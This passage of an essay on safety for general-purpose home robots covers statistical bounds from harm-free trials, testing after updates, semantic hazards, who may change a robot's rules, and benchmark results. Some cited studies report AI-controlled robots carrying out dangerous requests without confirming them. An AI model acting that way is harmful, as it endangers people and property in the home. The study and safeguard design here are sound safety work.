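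These trials can still show whether a robot's abilities carry over to new places, and the results vary widely. Physical Intelligence judged π0.5 successful at putting items in drawers, laundry in baskets and dishes in sinks. All the systems in RoboColosseum struggled to complete open-ended tasks reliably. On the humanoid testbed *LocoManiLab* (2026), the best of 12 policies averaged 15.5% success in unfamiliar scenes. The policy that did best on unfamiliar tasks had a 25.2% success rate on them, compared with 80.2% on familiar tasks.

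"Unfamiliar" also needs a definition. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a newer model that can use new kitchen appliances, including an air fryer in which it cooks a sweet potato. The Decoder pointed out that the training data included episodes of a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence considers those episodes "quite different", and they did involve a different robot. But much of what a robot does in a new home can still resemble its training data, so a maker should publish the closest matches from that data along with its results.

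Supervised trials in occupied homes would fill the gap these studies leave. A cautious order would be to test the robot in an empty home first, then with consenting adults, then with a pet whose owner is beside it. Trials with children should wait until the robot has passed the same scenarios with dummies, and an adult should stay within reach of the child throughout.

### How many harmless trials are enough?

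Suppose a robot completes $n$ trials without harming anyone or anything. If the true chance of harm in each trial is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make the record only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without harm, the upper bound on the chance of harm is about 1% per trial. If each chore carried that risk, a robot doing 20 chores a day would harm someone or something every five days on average. So 300 trials without harm can't rule out a robot that causes harm too often for most families to keep it.

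A supervisor's intervention has to count as a failure if it may have prevented harm. If there were six such interventions in the 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to about 4%.

The same reasoning works for hours. If harm occurs at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when

$$T \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

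To show that a robot causes fewer than one harm per 10,000 hours, a maker needs about 30,000 hours of testing without harm. One robot working eight hours a day would take more than ten years, while 100 robots would take less than six weeks. If one harm occurs, the maker needs about 47,000 hours in total.

A good robot can fail this test through bad luck. A robot that averages one harm per 100,000 hours, a tenth of the target rate, still has a 26% chance of causing at least one during the 30,000 hours. The maker should decide beforehand how many extra hours to run if that happens, because otherwise the maker will be tempted to explain the harm away.

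A rate of one harm per 10,000 hours may be acceptable for scratching furniture, but not for scalding toddlers. At that rate, 10,000 robots each working 500 hours a year could scald 500 toddlers a year. A target of one scald per 10 million hours would be more reasonable, but proving it directly would take 30 million hours of testing.

Staged trials can replace some of the testing in homes. Suppose a toddler grabs the robot's mug once in 1,000 hours. If testers stage 300 grabs with a dummy and the robot never spills on the dummy, the chance of a spill per grab is below about 1%. That means fewer than one such spill per 100,000 hours. Showing this through home testing alone would take 300,000 hours without a spill.

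This depends on the dummy pulling like a toddler and on a good estimate of how often toddlers grab mugs. It also works only for hazards that testers have thought of, so they still need many hours of testing in real homes.

### Why 300 trials in three homes are not 300 homes

The calculation for 300 trials assumed that the trials were independent, but trials in the same home share its floor, lighting, furniture and pets. If none of the three homes has a glass table, even a hundred trials in each won't show how the robot handles glass tables.

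Suppose one home in five contains something the robot handles dangerously, and that each trial in such a home has a one in ten chance of causing harm. With $H$ homes and $m$ trials in each, the chance of seeing no harm at all is

$$\big(0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9^m\big)^H.$$

| Homes | Trials in each | Chance that the tests miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 51% |
| 30 | 10 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.2% |

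All three programmes contain 300 trials. The first misses the problem about half the time, because there is a 51% chance that none of its three homes contains the hazard. Testing in 30 homes detects the problem nearly as well as testing in 300 and requires far less travel.

Testing in a few homes puts only a loose limit on the share of homes that would give the robot trouble. After three trouble-free homes, the 95% upper bound on that share is 63%. It falls to about 10% after 30 homes and 1% after 300. These figures assume that the maker picked the homes at random. If the maker chose tidy apartments without pets because they were easier to rent, testing in even 300 of them would show little about how the robot would perform in a farmhouse with four cats.

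RoboColosseum's 124 sites are a great improvement on three homes, though many weren't homes. RoboColosseum also found that the ranking from 400 to 500 well-chosen comparisons agreed about 90% with the ranking from the full data. But showing that a robot rarely hurts anyone takes much more evidence than finding out which of two robots is better at a task such as stacking cups.

### After an update

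Thirty thousand hours without harm are evidence about the software that ran during those hours, but an update can fix one fault and introduce another. When Nguyen, Wang and colleagues gave each robot policy 100 more demonstrations per task, the earlier rankings predicted the new ones poorly on all three types of robot they could compare. They measured performance rather than harm, but a change in training that alters how policies rank can also alter how a robot treats a blanket with a cat under it.

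How much of the earlier test evidence still applies after an update depends on what changed. New colours in the phone app shouldn't matter. A retrained policy could affect almost everything the robot does, except for limits it cannot alter, such as the maximum force of a motor too weak to crush a hand.

Suppose the robots have run for 2,000 hours without causing harm since a major update. Based on those hours alone, the upper bound on the rate of harm is one per 670 hours. If engineers give half weight to the 30,000 harmless hours before the update, the total is equivalent to 17,000 hours and the bound is one per 5,700. They can't test whether one half is the right weight, so they should also publish the bound based only on the hours since the update.

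Before releasing an update, the maker should rerun the simulated scenarios and paired tests on the old and new versions under identical conditions. It can then send the update to a small group of customers who have agreed to receive it early. But fifty robots that each work 500 hours a year will log only about 960 hours in two weeks, too few to learn much about rare injuries.

They can reveal changes in more common events, though. If the old version dropped something once every 50 hours, the group should have about 19 drops in those two weeks. If it has 40, the maker should stop the release and restore the old version. Choosing the 50 robots at random and comparing them with robots still running the old software makes it less likely that any difference comes from the homes or the time of year.

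A fleet of 1,000 such robots would reach 30,000 hours in about three weeks, but by then the update would already be running in 1,000 homes, where it would be tested on families and pets. If the maker updates the policy every two weeks, it will replace each version before that version has run for enough hours to meet the target.

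## Applying these practices to general-purpose robots

A maker can test a robot vacuum for months on its only job, but the owner of a general-purpose robot can ask it to do a chore nobody at the company has tried, such as draining pasta with a toddler in the kitchen.

Much of a robot vacuum's safety comes from its limited abilities. It weighs about 4 kg, stays on the floor and has no hands, so it isn't holding anything when it stops. Its owner can't instruct it to do a more dangerous job. These protections are easy to overlook because nobody had to add them, but a robot loses them when it gains arms, strength and the ability to follow open-ended instructions.

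The possible hazards also become too numerous to list. Suppose a home contains 100 kinds of object. A robot vacuum runs into them one at a time, so its designers can review 100 cases. A robot with hands can put any object on any other, which gives 9,900 combinations. Almost all are harmless, but a blanket on a space heater can start a fire. Whether some combinations are safe also depends on what is hot, wet or dirty.

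That example comes from *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes physical hazards, such as collisions and falls, from semantic hazards, which depend on what things are and how people use them. Handing uncut blueberries to a one-year-old is a semantic hazard. Semantic hazards often take longer to do harm. A robot can lay the blanket on the heater well within every force limit and be in another room when the fire starts, so a bumper or a protective stop wouldn't help.

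Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies on humanoids published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety.

### Valid and viable protection

Tsai and colleagues start from a protection, a physical outcome that the robot must preserve whatever its task, such as nobody getting burned. They accept that a robot will fail at some chores in an unfamiliar home. But its safety requirements should still apply when the situation or task changes, because the physical effects of its earlier actions remain. For example, the pan is still hot if the owner cancels "fry the eggs" halfway through.

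They argue that a protection has to stay both valid and viable. It is valid if the robot's current constraints fit the present scene and what has happened so far, and viable if the robot still has a safe way to obey them.

Suppose the robot takes a frying pan off the stove, sets it on a board and goes to tidy some toys, and ten minutes later a guest asks for the pan. If the robot has forgotten that the pan was on the stove, it may hand it over and burn the guest. The protection is then no longer valid, even if the robot has a rule against handing people hot things. The protection is valid but no longer viable if the robot remembers but is already carrying the pan across the room, with a toddler running at its legs and no table within reach.

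A correction can also come too late. If the robot finds out halfway across the room that the pan is hot, its usual fallback of standing still while holding the pan may no longer be safe, and it may not have time to carry out a different one.

This is a position paper. Tsai and colleagues have not built or tested the combined system, although other researchers have tested some of its parts separately.

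### Who may change a rule

A vision-language-action model may receive a homeowner's rule, a guest's request and a warning label all as language, with nothing to show which should take priority. According to Tsai and colleagues, putting the safety rules at the start of the instruction doesn't solve this, because coming first doesn't guarantee that they take priority over later requests.

One proposal is to give the model the task and the protection as two separate inputs. The protection would state the outcome to preserve, who set it and how far anyone may change it. The robot's observations could activate a protection or make it more specific, but couldn't rewrite it. A check outside the model would decide who may change it.

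For example, suppose a homeowner bars the robot from a bedroom and lets a guest ask it to fetch things. If the guest asks for a book from that bedroom, the robot should treat this as a request it can't carry out, not as a change to the rule. If the homeowner then allows one trip to the bedroom, the exception shouldn't weaken any other rule. It is unclear whether a neural network would keep requests, exceptions and rules separate after further training, or when instructions are long and conflict with each other.

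Benchmarks can't determine who has this authority. *ARC* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour, not what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site.

The robot would also have to recognise who is speaking, and families don't always agree on who is in charge. A maker could reduce the problem by making rules easier to tighten than to relax. Anyone in the room could tell the robot to stop or keep away from the cat, only a registered adult could lift a restriction, and nobody could authorise the robot to hand a toddler a hot pan. If the toddler shouted "stop" for fun, the only result would be some unfinished housework.

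### Looking again and remembering

A hot pan can look like a cold one. Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot identify the facts its safety depends on and seek more evidence whenever the answer could change which action is safe. It could use a thermal sensor on the pan, or lift one edge of a blanket to check underneath before folding it. If it still can't tell, it should choose an action that is safe in either case or leave the job undone.

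The robot doesn't have to investigate everything. If it is going to put the pan in an empty metal sink, the temperature hardly matters, but it should check before handing the pan to a person.

The robot also needs a memory for restrictions. An ordinary task memory may delete a fact once it no longer helps with the current chore, such as the pan's temperature when the robot is tidying toys. Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot record each restriction with the object it applies to, the evidence behind it and the evidence needed to lift it. The restriction then lasts until that evidence arrives or an authorised person changes it. For example, a dirty cloth would stay restricted until its rinse was finished, even if the robot had noted that the rinse had started.

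They accept a new observation, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model as evidence. A simple model of the pan's temperature is

$$T(t) = T_{\text{room}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{room}})\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

$T_0$ is the starting temperature and $\tau$ sets how slowly the pan cools. With invented values of 200 °C for the pan, 20 °C for the room and 15 minutes for $\tau$, the pan is still at 112 °C when the guest asks for it after ten minutes. It takes about half an hour in total to cool to 45 °C. The robot could lift the restriction then, but only if it knows that nobody has put the pan back on the stove, so measuring the temperature would be better.

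Keeping restrictions until evidence arrives could make a robot useless if it rarely looks for that evidence. A robot that adds ten restrictions a day has fewer than one in force on average if each lasts an hour, but 70 if each lasts a week, and the family will then run out of pans and cloths that the robot is allowed to handle.

### Leaving time to respond

Viability depends on timing, because the robot has to notice a hazard, decide what to do and finish doing it before harm occurs. If it needs half a second to notice a toddler and 3.5 seconds to set a pan down, a child running at 1.5 metres a second covers 6 metres in those 4 seconds. In most rooms the robot would therefore have to keep the pan within reach of a counter from the start. Li and colleagues also warn that a safety check can produce the right decision too late to be useful.

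Tsai and colleagues suggest four ways to save time: making the learned policy faster, letting quick reactions proceed without waiting for slower reasoning, predicting hazards earlier, and putting a safety filter below the model. These methods can be combined, but the fast layers have to preserve the meaning of the original rule. "Don't burn anyone" depends on the temperature of the pan as well as its distance from people, so a fast layer that only receives distances can't enforce it.

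*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the filter. A safety layer under a general policy kept an air hockey robot from colliding with its surroundings, without retraining the policy for safety. This is encouraging for makers who often replace their policies. But the edges of an air hockey table don't move, and avoiding them when their positions are known is much easier than protecting a cat.

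### What developers have documented

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* sets out an approach with several of these features. It describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard has to pass through every slice to cause an accident.

Layers of protection work best when they miss different hazards. If three layers each miss one hazard in ten, independently, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But suppose half of each layer's misses are hazards the cameras can't see, such as a cat under a blanket. All three layers miss those hazards, so about one hazard in 20 gets through.

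The company also separates slow reasoning from fast control. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the next step while a vision-language-action model carries out the current one, according to Hansen and Xu. Parada describes another model that runs on the robot itself, which would help if the internet connection dropped.

The reasoning model still misjudges progress too often for a robot to lift a restriction based on its output alone. Hansen and Xu report that it placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time. Some of the errors may have put a frame only in the neighbouring fifth, but a robot could still conclude that it had finished rinsing a cloth when it hadn't. The model was better at identifying when an event happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That timing is precise enough for many chores, but a running toddler covers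 1.4 metres in 0.96 seconds.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that the ability of an earlier version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, to stop when people come near is ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The newer model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including those in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Carrying hot tea past a toddler seems to be such a use, so a maker who builds a home robot on this model needs protections that don't depend on it. Google DeepMind doesn't explain in its release posts who may lift a restriction or how long the robot retains one.

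1X keeps some of the safety of a narrow robot by giving NEO no-go zones and banning it from picking up hot, sharp or very heavy things. Tsai and colleagues accept such limits as a useful complement to their proposals. Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. A motor can be too weak to lift a heavy box whether or not the robot recognises the box, but a ban on hot objects works only if the robot can tell that an object is hot.

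Figure's Helix also pairs a slow network with a fast one. Figure describes this pairing as a way to control the robot's body, so an assessor can't infer from its descriptions that the fast network would follow a safety rule. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the robots in this field were still far from ready for the home, despite impressive demonstrations.

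### Will better models make these layers unnecessary?

A sufficiently capable model might work out for itself that the pan is hot, remember it and put the pan somewhere safe. Some recent evidence supports this. RoboRisk, the benchmark in *LEASH*, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. In one, the robot is about to put a dumbbell in a laundry basket when a cat jumps in. In another, it moves a pan that is being heated onto a wooden board and is then asked to put the pan in someone's hands.

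The researchers ran general-purpose AI models with and without a safety system, also called LEASH. The system gives the model a written safety policy and adds three checks: one on the request, one on each proposed action, and one just before the robot opens its gripper or pours. The table shows how often runs were harmful, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Model | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, alone | Real arm, with LEASH |
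|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Even without LEASH, the best models did much less harm than the worst. Apart from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, the models forgot a hazard from an earlier round only twice, once by serving a pear to someone who had mentioned a pear allergy. The sequences of rounds were short, though, and a home robot may have to remember an allergy for years.

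LEASH reduced harm for every model and added less than 2% to the running time for two of them. The checks weren't tested separately from the written policy, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from them. In simulation, the first check blocked only about half of the unsafe requests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, guided by the policy, refused the rest. A capable model with good written rules may therefore need fewer outside checks than a weak one.

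Removing the checks would still be risky. Thirteen harmless runs are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. The 276 harmless simulated runs with GPT-6 Astra give a bound of about 1%, but they repeat 92 tasks three times each, so the real uncertainty is greater. LEASH also needs better memory, because its checks on actions cover only the last five actions. They could let the robot hand over a pan that it took off the stove before it tidied the toys.

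Sun and Zhang (2026) provide evidence against relying on capability for safety in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*. They tested models that control a robot arm by writing programs. In 17 of the tasks, the user made an innocent request that was dangerous in that scene, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 12 of these tasks when set to reason briefly, 13 at a medium setting and 16 when set to reason at length.

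With so few tasks, this is weak evidence that more reasoning makes a robot more dangerous. But none of the models ever refused or asked the user to confirm. The five tasks that ended harmlessly at the lowest setting did so only because the robot tried to do what the user asked and failed. A more capable robot would lose that protection.

The two studies found very different harm rates for GPT-6 Astra because they used different tasks and software, so neither rate predicts what would happen in a home. Together, the studies suggest that better models cause fewer accidents through poor control, but may carry out more of the requests they fail to recognise as dangerous.

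People will also give a better robot more to do. If a new model halves the harm per chore and the family gives it four times as many chores, the total harm doubles.

Tsai and colleagues agree that safety needs better perception, memory and control, but they argue that every robot eventually reaches the limit of what it can do and still needs to fail safely when it does. For example, a robot that can't deliver a hot drink may still be able to put it down away from people.

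Training could make this more likely, but adding more of the usual data may not help. Sinha and colleagues note that most researchers collect and release demonstrations of experts succeeding, which contain few examples of what to do when things go wrong. They reject the idea that a maker can build a capable robot first and make it safe afterwards. Recording dangerous situations could put people at risk, so makers may need simulation or videos of people for some of the missing examples.

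Better models could eventually replace many handwritten rules about objects. They are much less likely to remove the need for weak motors, a reachable stop button or a safe place to put the pan, because those protections matter most when the model is wrong.

### What carries over

A practice transfers best if it doesn't depend on knowing the chore in advance.

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Reason |
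|---|---|---|
| Naming the people, animals and property to protect | Directly | The same family, pets and belongings are in the home whichever robot the owner buys. |
| Recording injuries, near misses and working hours | Directly | The records don't depend on the chore, and a robot that does more has more to record. |
| Testing in simulation and with dummies before testing near people | Directly | A stronger robot makes an early mistake around people more costly. |
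| Limiting weight, speed and force | With changes | The robot needs enough strength for its chores, and a gentle arm can still pour hot tea on someone. |
| Treating unseen space as blocked | With changes | The robot has to reach into bags and laundry, so it needs a way to look inside first. |
| Setting keep-out zones | With changes | Arms can reach over a boundary, and the robot must know who may lift it. |
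| Filtering unsafe actions | With changes | A filter can work under many policies, but its limits must change with the load and the scene. |
| Detecting unreliable behaviour | With changes | Engineers need to recalibrate the detector for new chores and train it on harm as well as task failure. |
| Asking the owner or a remote operator | With changes | More kinds of chore bring more questions, and not everyone who answers may relax a safety rule. |
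| Ruling out dangerous chores | With changes | The robot must recognise a forbidden chore when someone describes it in unfamiliar words. |
| Relying on a fixed list of dangerous objects | No | Many hazards come from combinations and history, such as a blanket on a heater or a pan that was recently on the stove. |
| Stopping or cutting power as the answer to every problem | No | The robot may be holding something dangerous, squeezing someone or balancing on two legs. |
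| Treating safety at one chore as evidence for all chores | No | A thousand harmless hours of folding towels show very little about frying eggs. |
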